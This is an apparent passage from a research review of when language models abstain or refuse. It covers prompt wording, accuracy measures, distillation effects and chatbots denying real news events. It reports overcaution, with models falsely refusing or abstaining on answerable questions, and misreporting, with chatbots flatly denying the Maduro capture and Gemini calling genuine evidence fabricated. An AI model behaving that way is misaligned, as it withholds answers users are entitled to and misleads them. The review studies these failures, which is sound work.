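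Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points moved each model's missed-abstention rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. Telling the model that there might be no valid option had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash missed 31.2% of the abstentions when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and 9.1% when it also included this instruction. For GPT-4.1-nano, the rate fell from 75.7% to 45.5%. A general instruction about uncertainty helped less, and three of the six models did slightly or clearly worse with it than with the scoring rule alone. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong option isn't necessarily uncertain.

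However, the penalties in this test were mild. If a right answer earned 4 points throughout, as it did in the main version, a model would break even by answering when its chance of being right was 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. A model that was fairly sure of its choice should have answered in all three cases, so the small effect of the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks, though this problem doesn't apply to the effect of the instruction.

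### Whether the option is there

Kim and Jung's models always had the option to abstain. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, compared an option to abstain that appears only in the instructions with one printed among the answers. They used QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. In one version, called answer pooling, they put the options for five questions about one passage into a single list and deleted the right answers to two of the questions. The instructions allowed the model to match a question with "none". In the other version, they asked each question separately and printed "none of these" among its options.

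The printed option to abstain lowered the missed-abstention rate of all 11 models and raised the false-refusal rate of ten. The tradeoff between the two errors varies by model, as the rates for three of them show.

| Model | Missed abstentions, pooled | Missed abstentions, printed option | False refusals, pooled | False refusals, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
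| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |

Of every 100 questions, 40 had no right answer, so the model should decline them. For Qwen3-32B, the printed option adds about 19 correct abstentions and 6 to 7 false refusals per 100 questions. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it adds about 6 correct abstentions and 7 to 8 false refusals. The option is a clear gain for a model that hardly ever abstains without it, but not for one that already abstains fairly often.

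The printed option may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. The pooled list is much longer and contains plausible answers to neighbouring questions, so a model has more wrong answers to choose from. The models also had to answer with little or no reasoning first.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that all had answers, so every abstention was a false refusal. In two sets of logic puzzles about whether a conclusion was true or false, three recent models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and adding the option lowered their accuracy. In four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time. Moving "Unknown" within the list or labelling the answers A, B and C had little effect.

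The puzzles themselves may explain the difference. In both sets, "Unknown" was originally the right answer to some puzzles, those whose premises leave the conclusion open. A model may therefore treat it as a normal answer to a logic puzzle, whereas ordinary exam questions seldom have a correct answer like that. The models chose "Unknown" much more often when it was right, so they were not choosing it indiscriminately. Fact-checking also has a standard undecided verdict, and *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) reports that a language model offered "Not Enough Evidence" tended to choose it too often. Later fact-checking systems have often underused this verdict, as the AVeriTeC results showed.

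### What the option is called

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" and with "I don't know", and found no significant difference in abstention. They then tried "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which are unrelated to uncertainty, and abstention stayed within 6.2 percentage points of the rate for "Unknown". One model wrote in its reasoning that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". In these puzzles, models used the third option to abstain almost regardless of its name.

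The abstention option's name can matter more when it includes a reason. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to photographs and asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box. The models could choose one of four objects or abstain with a fifth option, which was either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The fog's density is given as a visibility range, the distance at which a black object almost disappears. Each cell in the table gives the abstention rate with the reason first, then the rate with "I don't know".

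| Model | Clear image | Visibility 15.6 m | Visibility 7.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1% / 0% | 44% / 19% | 85% / 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2% / 0% | 59% / 34% | 97% / 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% / 3% | 50% / 46% | 92% / 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3% / 1% | 64% / 41% | 95% / 88% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 96% / 48% | 99% / 83% | 100% / 99% |

In the thicker fog, at 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on 85% of the questions when the option to abstain included the reason and on 53% when it didn't. The other models changed much less, and Fauzan and Surya conclude that the reason matters for at least one of the five models. But in the lighter fog, at 15.6 metres, including the reason also raised abstention by 25 percentage points for InternVL3.5-2B and by 23 for Qwen3-VL-4B. These two models had little room to change in the thicker fog because they abstained on almost everything with either wording.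 Only Gemma-4-E2B abstained at nearly the same rate with either wording throughout.

Abstaining more often wasn't always better. At 15.6 metres, the first four models in the table could still identify between 67% and 74% of the objects when they had to answer, so many of the additional abstentions may have replaced right answers. SmolVLM2-2.2B chose the option with the reason for 96% of the clear images, although it could identify 85% of the objects in them. This was worse than a needless "I don't know", because the reason it gave was a false claim about the picture.

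The option with the reason barely helped when the question had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the object in the box was a car. At 7.8 metres, four of the models chose it at most 10% of the time and never chose "I don't know". They mostly said "No". In Ling and colleagues' experiment, questions with two possible answers drew the most abstentions, so the number of possible answers can't be what determines how often models abstain. The fog experiment was also limited because the models had only 2 to 5 billion parameters, the fog was synthetic, and the two options differed in length and phrasing as well as in whether they gave a reason.

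An instruction to refuse can work even if it doesn't give missing evidence as the reason. Suresh and colleagues added instructions to questions that nobody could answer from the accompanying picture. An instruction to refuse if the picture had too little evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. An instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence, raised it by 18 to 41 points. For the smallest of the three models, this vaguer instruction worked better. An instruction about unsafe requests changed the rate by −2 to +13 points, which is unsurprising because it also included a direction to answer harmless requests normally. Since none of the questions could be answered, these figures don't measure how often the instructions would make models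 refuse questions they could answer.

No published experiment appears to directly compare "unanswerable", "unverifiable" and "I don't know" as names for the same option. AbstentionBench doesn't provide this comparison, because Kirichenko and colleagues' judge puts "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't say" in a single class. Ling and colleagues' labels gave no reason for abstaining, so their results are weak evidence that the choice would hardly matter. "Unanswerable" attributes the problem to the question and "unverifiable" attributes it to the evidence, so these two labels may act more like the option about the unclear image.

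Another of Ling and colleagues' results suggests that models would not use such labels accurately. They asked the three models whether they had abstained on the logic puzzles because of their own inability or because the puzzle was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" at least 94.6% of the time, although every puzzle had an answer. If a prompt offered both "unanswerable" and "I don't know", models might therefore choose "unanswerable" for questions that have an answer they can't find.

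### The rest of the conversation

Wording unrelated to abstaining can also change how often a model declines. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 small and medium-sized open models to take on a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then classify a text. When the task was to rate how offensive the text was, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than without a persona. Llama3.2-3B, a later model, almost never refused. Models refused more often when the prompt left the form of the reply open than when it required a label. Many of these were probably safety refusals, but the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which doesn't separate safety refusals from abstentions.

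Earlier claims about the answer have a more direct effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open models difficult questions without any sources and kept the questions the models got wrong. They then asked each question again, with some passages and the model's own wrong answer already in the conversation. In one version, the model's earlier reply was "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In another, the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The models had no search tools in this part of the study.

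Some of the supplied passages were on the right subject but did not contain the right answer, so abstaining was usually the best response. With these passages, the confident earlier reply lowered the abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss. The insisting user raised the rate by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it for Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

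The fall in Gemma's abstention led to more wrong answers. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. The conversation was then given a confident wrong answer that appeared to be Gemma's own and that the passages didn't support. Gemma still abstained on 190 of the 383 questions, but it repeated the wrong answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31.

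A user's insistence on a false claim mostly helped when the passages lacked the answer, because the model was right not to endorse the claim. But when the passages contained the right answer, the insistence made gpt-oss abstain on 8.3% of the questions instead of 0.4%, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. The model endorsed the user's wrong answer less often than it abstained, but the most useful reply would have been to correct the user.

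Pagadala and colleagues warn against attributing the additional abstentions to social pressure. The user's claim comes with the request "Please confirm it", and a model without supporting evidence can naturally reply "I cannot confirm that", which their rule counts as an abstention. The two versions also differ in who makes the claim and how, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's certainty from that of the request to confirm. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm a rumour about the senator may therefore get "I can't confirm that" partly because the question used the word "confirm".

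## Whether abstaining makes the answers more accurate

A prompt that makes a model decline more questions doesn't necessarily make its remaining answers more accurate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer all of them. If it declines 40 at random, it should lose about 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones. That leaves 36 right out of 60, still 60%. If it instead declines 30 questions it would have got wrong and 10 it would have got right, it gets 50 out of 60 right, or 83%.

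Whether this last model has become more accurate depends on how you measure accuracy. Its *selective accuracy*, the share of right answers among the questions it answered, rose from 60% to 83%, but its total number of right answers fell from 60 to 50. Its ability to answer the questions hasn't changed, since it would still get 60 right if it had to answer them all. A developer could truthfully advertise the cautious version as more accurate even though it gives users fewer right answers.

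Abstaining can't raise the total by itself, because it only removes answers. It raises selective accuracy if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Let *p* be the share of questions the model gets right when it has to answer, *K* the share of its right answers that it keeps, and *E* the share of its wrong answers that it withholds. Selective accuracy is then

*pK* / (*pK* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *E*)),

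which is higher than *p* exactly when *K* + *E* is greater than 1. Declining at random gives *K* = 0.6 and *E* = 0.4, which add up to 1. The better choice of questions gives 0.83 and 0.75.

### Making a model answer what it declined

*K* and *E* depend on answers that the model never gave, so researchers have to ask for them. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model answer or decline each question, then made it guess the answers to the ones it had declined. The prompt they were testing, also called I-CALM, contains a request for the model to state its confidence, a set of payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

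The questions came from PopQA, a set of answerable factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. The confidence threshold, which isn't a prompt, ranks the answers by the model's stated confidence and withholds the lowest-ranked ones, here as many as I-CALM withheld.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy | Right if it answers everything |
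|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 | 46.7% | 46 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 78.0% | 48 |
| Confidence threshold | 38 | 18 | 44 | 67.7% | 46 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 64.5% | 45 |

The last column hardly changes, so none of these methods added to the model's knowledge. Compared with the plain question, I-CALM removed 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The simple instruction removed 46 wrong answers but also 22 right ones, about half of the right answers the model gave to the plain question.

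The choice between I-CALM and the simple instruction depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Under the payoffs in I-CALM's prompt, I-CALM earns about 34 points per 100 questions and the simple instruction about 45, while declining every question would earn 40. Zong and colleagues prefer I-CALM because they judge the methods by *K* + *E* − 1, which is 0 for declining at random and 1 for withholding every wrong answer and no right one. I-CALM scores 0.44 on this measure and the simple instruction 0.35. The simple instruction also led Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

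Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved on the confidence threshold by 28.7% on average across three models, but it did 8% worse with GPT-5 mini. It did 16% better with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% better with Llama 3 8B, which is by far the oldest of the three.

### Separating caution from judgement

A model that answers nearly everything has a *K* + *E* − 1 close to zero, even if it could tell perfectly well which of its answers are doubtful. The measure therefore mixes how often a model declines with how well it chooses. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose an index that tries to measure only the choice. If *r*ᵢ is the probability that the model declines question *i*, and *w*ᵢ the probability that it gets the question wrong when it has to answer, then

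Refusal Index = correlation of rank(*r*ᵢ) with rank(*w*ᵢ).

The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a question it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two likelihoods are unrelated. The index uses only ranks, so it stays the same if the model becomes equally more cautious about every question.

Nobody can observe these probabilities in a single run, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs. In the first, the model answers or declines each question. In the second, it gets the declined questions again with a prompt that requires an answer. Together, the runs give the share of questions the model declined, the share it got wrong, and the share it both declined and got wrong.

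The estimate assumes that each question has two hidden scores that follow bell curves, one for the model's inclination to decline and one for the difficulty of the question. The model declines if the first score passes a cutoff and errs if the second passes another. Pan and colleagues find the correlation *ρ* between the scores that best explains the overlap, and convert it to a correlation of ranks:

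Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

In the opening example, the model declined 40 questions and would have got 40 wrong if it had answered every question. Thirty questions were in both groups, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.80 and an index of about 0.78. Declining 40 questions at random would put 16 in both groups on average and give an index of 0.

Pan and colleagues tested five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that asked for more or less caution. Going from the least to the most cautious run raised selective accuracy by 49% and lowered the number of right answers by 80%, each relative to its average value. The index rose by only 7% on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 19% to a rise of 42% for Gemma 3 12B. The index therefore isn't perfectly stable, but the prompts affected how often the models declined much more than which questions they were most inclined to decline.

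Removing any part of Zong and colleagues' prompt lowered *K* + *E* − 1 for GPT-5 mini, which seems to contradict this, but the parts also changed how often the model declined. Pan and colleagues' formula, applied to Zong and colleagues' published figures, gives an index of about 0.64 for the full prompt, between 0.62 and 0.65 without the payoffs or without the principles, and about 0.54 without the request to state a confidence. So the payoffs and principles mainly made this model more cautious, while stating a confidence seems to have helped it choose when to decline. The published figures are rounded and cover one model, and the principles mattered more for Gemini and Llama.

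Across 16 models, Pan and colleagues found only a weak link between the index and the number of right answers. A model's family predicted its index better than its size did, and Anthropic's models scored highest. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is probably out of date.

### An option that is never right

Declining can also become a habit that has nothing to do with doubt. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied small models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Developers often test such models for social bias with questions that give no basis for choosing between two people, so that "unknown" is the right answer. Rath separates three things that can affect the results of such a test:

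- *Refusal loss*: after training, the model picks the stereotyped answer to a question it used to decline.
- *Sampling churn*: the same change occurs between two runs of a model that nobody has altered, because the model picks its words partly at random.
- *Option capture*: the model chooses the abstention option whenever a question offers it.

In one unaltered model, OLMo 2 1B, 27% of the abstentions in one run became stereotyped answers in another, compared with less than 1% in Gemma 2 2B. Anyone who compares two prompts after running each only once may therefore mistake this churn for an effect of the wording.

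Rath measured option capture by adding "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that already had a right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the unaltered SmolLM2 1.7B chose the new option 7% of the time and lost no accuracy. Rath had trained another version to prefer "unknown" on ambiguous bias questions and the right person on clear ones. That version chose "Cannot be determined" for 86.5% of the science questions, and its accuracy fell by 49 percentage points.

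An easier set of science questions tests how training a model to abstain affects its knowledge. The models in the middle rows were trained on data that included examples of choosing "unknown" on bias questions. For the model in the last row, Rath paired each ambiguous question with a clear version and its right answer, and took the rest of the training data from a larger model.

| SmolLM2 1.7B | Right, option absent | Right, option offered | Chose the option |
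|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| 1% "unknown" examples | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 7% "unknown" examples | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% paired examples | 34% | 1% | 99% |

The models in the middle rows still answered correctly when they weren't given the option to decline. The model in the last row had also lost much of its ability to answer. The two failures look the same in a test that always offers this option.

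Training with 1% "unknown" examples raised the model's selective accuracy, the share of answered questions it got right, but cut its number of right answers by more than half. The trained model answered at most 37 of every 100 questions and got 34 right, a selective accuracy of about 92%. The unaltered model answered 86 and got 73 right, or 85%.

Option capture doesn't require such training. The unaltered SmolLM2 360M chose "Cannot be determined" for 93% of the ARC-Challenge questions. All of Rath's students had 3.8 billion parameters or fewer, so these results provide little evidence about how often capture occurs in large models.

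### Other ways to find a doubtful answer

If a model's decision to decline is unreliable, a developer can look for another sign of doubt. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a model each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. A program keeps the first answer if the model repeats it, and records an abstention if the model picks "I don't know" or a different answer.

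The test used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of four datasets. Wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 20%, while about 9% of all questions went from a right answer to an abstention. Average selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that were answered correctly, rose from 59.8% to 68.4%.

Offering "I don't know" and accepting the model's choice raised accuracy to only 61.0%, because the models rarely chose that option. On one dataset, Qwen3 4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to some other option. The added option worked by leading the model to change answers it had no firm basis for. Any other small change to the question might do the same, but the experiment didn't test other ways of asking twice. A similar double-check by Kalai and colleagues, which asked the same question both times, also cut errors.

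Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also report the share of questions that end in a wrong answer or the loss of a right one. It fell from 40.3% to 29.4%, compared with 32.6% when the model was asked to check its own answer. But the self-checking figure equals the error rate for that method, which would mean that no model rejected any of its own right answers in 1,600 questions. That is hard to believe, so the advantage over self-checking is uncertain. The benefit also shrinks as models improve, and on the fitted trend line it disappears for a model that already gets about 83% of the questions right.

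A threshold applied by a program can also preserve more right answers than an invitation to abstain. In Moon's study, the "I abstain" line left about 7% of questions answered, 82% of them correctly. An outside threshold of 50% left 46% answered, 71% of them correctly, which gave more than five times as many right answers.

A fact-checking system can gather evidence before deciding whether to abstain. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 tools to search the web and scholarly papers and to run code. The model then judged each of 95 claims to be confirmed, refuted or uncertain, without a separate program making the final decision. It judged 89 claims to be confirmed or refuted (93.7% coverage) and was right about 87 of them (97.8% selective accuracy).

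When the same model searched the web without the option to abstain, it got 93 of the 95 claims right, or 97.9%. Abstaining therefore brought no gain in selective accuracy over this simpler system. Since the simpler system made only two mistakes, it must have been right about at least four of the six claims that the cautious one called uncertain. Three of the six were true and three were false.

Yang values abstention as protection against weak evidence. Five of the six uncertain verdicts rested on web pages, news or forums rather than stronger sources, but so did most of the other verdicts. The test had only 95 claims and few errors to prevent, so it can't show much about how well the model chose which claims to leave undecided.

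### Right answers without evidence

One objection to having a model decline to answer when it lacks evidence is that it may have learned the answer in training, so requiring evidence will discard correct answers.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured how often this could happen. They call a passage sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. The answer needn't be correct, because a system has to apply the test without access to the correct answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, since this could be Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

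A model used this definition to sort the questions in three datasets, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of a test sample. When the passages were insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. A system that always abstained in these cases would have given none of those correct answers.

Not all of them came from memory. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time. In others, part of the answer was in the passages and the model supplied the rest. One question was about the original voice of the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages included the facts that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

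When the model withholds a good guess, the loss is greater for a user who wants the most likely answer than for one who wants a claim verified. Without a supporting passage, the second user cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The chatbot could serve both by giving its answer from memory and saying that it found no source.

Joren and colleagues suggest deciding whether to answer by using both the language model's stated or estimated confidence and whether the passages were sufficient. They trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from these two signals and withheld an answer if the predicted risk was too high. For the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy on those questions by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. Adding the second signal made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on the hardest dataset, where it got only 18% of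 the questions right.

Irrelevant passages can also make a model decline to answer without any such rule. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, identified questions that Qwen 2.5 7B could usually answer from memory. The model declined none of them without documents, but declined 35.5% when given ten irrelevant documents. Across the whole test, its accuracy on the questions it did answer (selective accuracy) fell from 41% to 17%.

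Pan and colleagues found a similar weakness. Five models had an average Refusal Index of 0.48 on questions asked without documents, and 0.32 when half of the questions came with passages that lacked the answer. *MemoReason* (2026), however, did not find that memory affects the decision. Models were about equally good at refusing when a document lacked the evidence, whether the document was about real facts or was a fictional version.

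Zhou and colleagues propose measuring the model's uncertainty first without any documents and then with them, to see how much the documents change it. If the model was already confident without them, a system can use its answer from memory. When Qwen was given ten irrelevant documents, a plain uncertainty threshold made it decline 77% of the questions it should have answered. The two-step check reduced this to 28%.

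### When new wording changes accuracy

A chatbot can change the wording of its replies without becoming more accurate. If it declines the same 40 questions with "This can't be verified" instead of "I don't know", it makes a different claim, but its selective accuracy, its number of right answers and its knowledge stay the same. Adding caveats to wrong answers can raise selective accuracy if the grader counts hedged answers as abstentions, but the answers themselves are no more accurate.

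Changing how the prompt describes abstention can improve selective accuracy if it changes which questions the model declines and the model can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The gain is likely to be largest for a model that can do this but answers almost everything by default, as GPT-5 mini did. A model that can't will withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate, whatever the wording.

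A prompt may also change the answers themselves. Counting its forced guesses, Llama 3 8B would have got about 31% of the PopQA questions right with a plain prompt and about 27% with I-CALM. Training can improve a model's choice of what to decline, and better evidence can improve its answers far more than caution does. When Zhou and colleagues replaced one of the ten irrelevant documents with a helpful one, Qwen answered every question and got 86% right.

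A developer may have to make a model less cautious to get it to give more of the right answers it already knows. The accuracy of Rath's model with 7% "unknown" examples rose from 4% to 75% when "Cannot be determined" was removed from the list of options.

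## Recent events that a model cannot confirm

A chatbot's training data ended months ago, so when a user asks about this morning's news, it has to search the web or say that it can't tell what happened. Some chatbots have done neither, and have told users that real events didn't take place.

One example is the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. US helicopters flew over Caracas amid explosions at around 2 am local time, and President Donald Trump announced the capture a few hours later. That morning the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro, and reported their replies in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which reprints part of the article, puts the test a little before 9 am Eastern time, about eight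 hours after the explosions. The news was easy to find by then. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) is timestamped 8:35 am.

### Three replies to one question

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It added that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably mixed up real events, perhaps because of sensational headlines or misinformation on social media.

Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It also said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims of his capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

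Claude replied that it had no information about such an event, then searched the web.

| Chatbot | What was true | What was false or unsupported | What a sound "cannot verify" would have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | People do sometimes mistake threats or sanctions for military action | There was no capture, Maduro was in power, and the user was confused | "My training data end in September 2024 and I haven't searched, so I can't say whether this happened" |
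| Perplexity | Maduro was in office in late 2025 | No credible source had reported the capture, it had not happened, and the user had probably seen misinformation | "My information ends in late 2025, so I can't say whether this has happened since" |
| Claude | Its training data contained nothing about the event | Nothing, as long as it didn't treat this as evidence against the event | What it said, although the search made abstaining unnecessary |

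ChatGPT concluded that the event was false because it had no evidence of it, but its memory could not have contained any. Perplexity's reply is more misleading in one respect, because a user would reasonably think Perplexity had searched that morning's news and found nothing.

Both replies also hedged the wrong claim. They used "likely" when explaining the user's mistake, but stated without hedging that there had been no capture.

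The word "invaded" in the question was debatable, since a night raid that ends with the capture of a president isn't obviously an invasion. A careful chatbot could have objected to that word while confirming the rest, but ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected the rest as well.

### Cutoff or missing search

Wired called the wrong replies "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave Wired a similar explanation, that language models on their own are "stuck in the past", and repeats it in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

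Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism rejected this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). On 5 January, the center gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't explain the difference.

The Tow Center instead blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching is slow and expensive, so an automated system decides whether each question needs it, and the companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, this means the system used less computing power on the question and may have relied on old data.

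The retest is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a lot can change in two days. ChatGPT also answered correctly when Marcus tried it a couple of hours after Wired did, and he assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Neither retest shows whether there was a patch or an automated system just happened to choose differently the second time.

Wired's own test is better evidence for the Tow Center's view. Claude had no memory of the event either, but when asked at about the same time, it searched. Marcus reports that neither Claude nor Google's chatbot got the news wrong.

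Models answer questions about recent news much more accurately when they can search the web. In a larger test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six got more than 90% right. In a separate comparison, models scored 89% to 97% with web search and 51% to 61% without it. Failures to find the right source caused over 70% of all errors.

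The two explanations are compatible. ChatGPT's memory didn't contain the event because of the cutoff, and ChatGPT relied on that memory because it didn't search. Neither explains why it denied the event instead of replying "I don't know", which a model can do without searching.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their training data ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about dated news events without a search tool and told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. On events after the estimated end of each model's training data, GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, declined only 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%. A cutoff therefore doesn't force a model to make false claims about later events. Most of these questions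 asked for a name or a detail, so they don't measure how often a model would deny that an event took place.

The Tow Center also objects to the wording. It argues that replies like Perplexity's imply that the user has fallen for misinformation and risk persuading people that someone has manipulated them. It offers no measurements of this effect, and a later section covers what readers come to believe. But the objection is valid even if no reader was persuaded, because neither chatbot had any evidence about where the user got the story.

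The Tow Center is too generous when it concedes that Perplexity's reply was "technically accurate" because it gave late 2025 as the date of its information. That date applies only to the statement that Maduro was president, not to the statements that there had been no capture and no credible reporting.

### When a model has the wrong date

A model that knew its information was over a year old would have good reason to doubt its denial, but models often don't know how old their information is. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and forgot to turn on its search tool. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, it called them fabrications and pointed out supposed signs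 of AI manipulation. Once the search tool was on, the model confirmed the date and apologised.

Gemini was right that a user could have faked all of this material. But if the material was genuine, the signs of manipulation Gemini described can't have been real. Gemini also had a good reason to believe Karpathy. Developers release models months after their training data end, and people then use them for months or years, so a model should expect the current date to be well after its cutoff. A sound reply would have been "I can't confirm the date, but it is probably later than my training data suggest."

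Telling a model the date may not fully solve the problem. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. They asked the model for the year, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checked the tense of the next verb. "Was" implies that 1960 is past. The current year implied by tense is the first one for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones.

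In 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the year implied by their verb tenses was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the implied year by putting "The current year is" and a year in the system prompt, for each year from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had trained with such prompts named the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the other models tested. It always named the given year, and its tenses matched that year 53.3% of the time.

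A model might therefore state the correct date and still write as if it were an earlier year. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy's experience as an example of the harm this can do, but they didn't test whether models with an outdated implied year deny recent events. Another of their results suggests that a model's implied year is only loosely connected to whether it denies recent events. When the prompt named an event, such as the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, instead of a year, the models they tested mostly used the past tense, even for events that hadn't happened yet.

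Models can also give the wrong date for their own training cutoff. Grok-4 gave Pęzik and colleagues a cutoff of November 2023, about a year before the date that its developer stated and their tests supported. Users therefore have reason to be wary of a reply that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff" and then names a date.

### Why suspicion can't replace evidence

Suppose someone had seen a hoax and asked Wired's question on 3 December 2025, a month before the raid. A model that doesn't search and doesn't know the date would receive the same words as when Wired asked, so it would be just as likely to deny the event.

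Let *D* be the probability that the model denies the event, *A* the probability that it accepts it as real, and *N* the probability that it abstains. These add up to 1. Denying is the error in January, and accepting is the error in December, so the two error rates add up to

*D* + *A* = 1 − *N*.

If the model never abstains, reducing false denials increases false acceptances by the same amount. Making the model more suspicious would protect users from the December hoax but misinform them in January by denying a true claim. Abstaining more often can lower both error rates, but it leaves users without an answer. A search can lower both and still give users an answer, because it finds different pages on the two days.

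Real and invented news are rarely worded identically, so in practice a model has a little more to go on. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how much this helps. They had a model write fake news reports about invented events to mislead AI forecasting systems. They then showed four other models 195 fabricated passages and 780 genuine ones from 2026, one at a time and with the date. They asked the models, which had no other way to check, whether each passage was fabricated.

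| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

These models also flagged almost half of the real news, so the first column alone overstates how well they detect fakes. If one article in a hundred were fabricated, a model with these average rates would flag about 46 of the hundred, and only one of those would be a fake.

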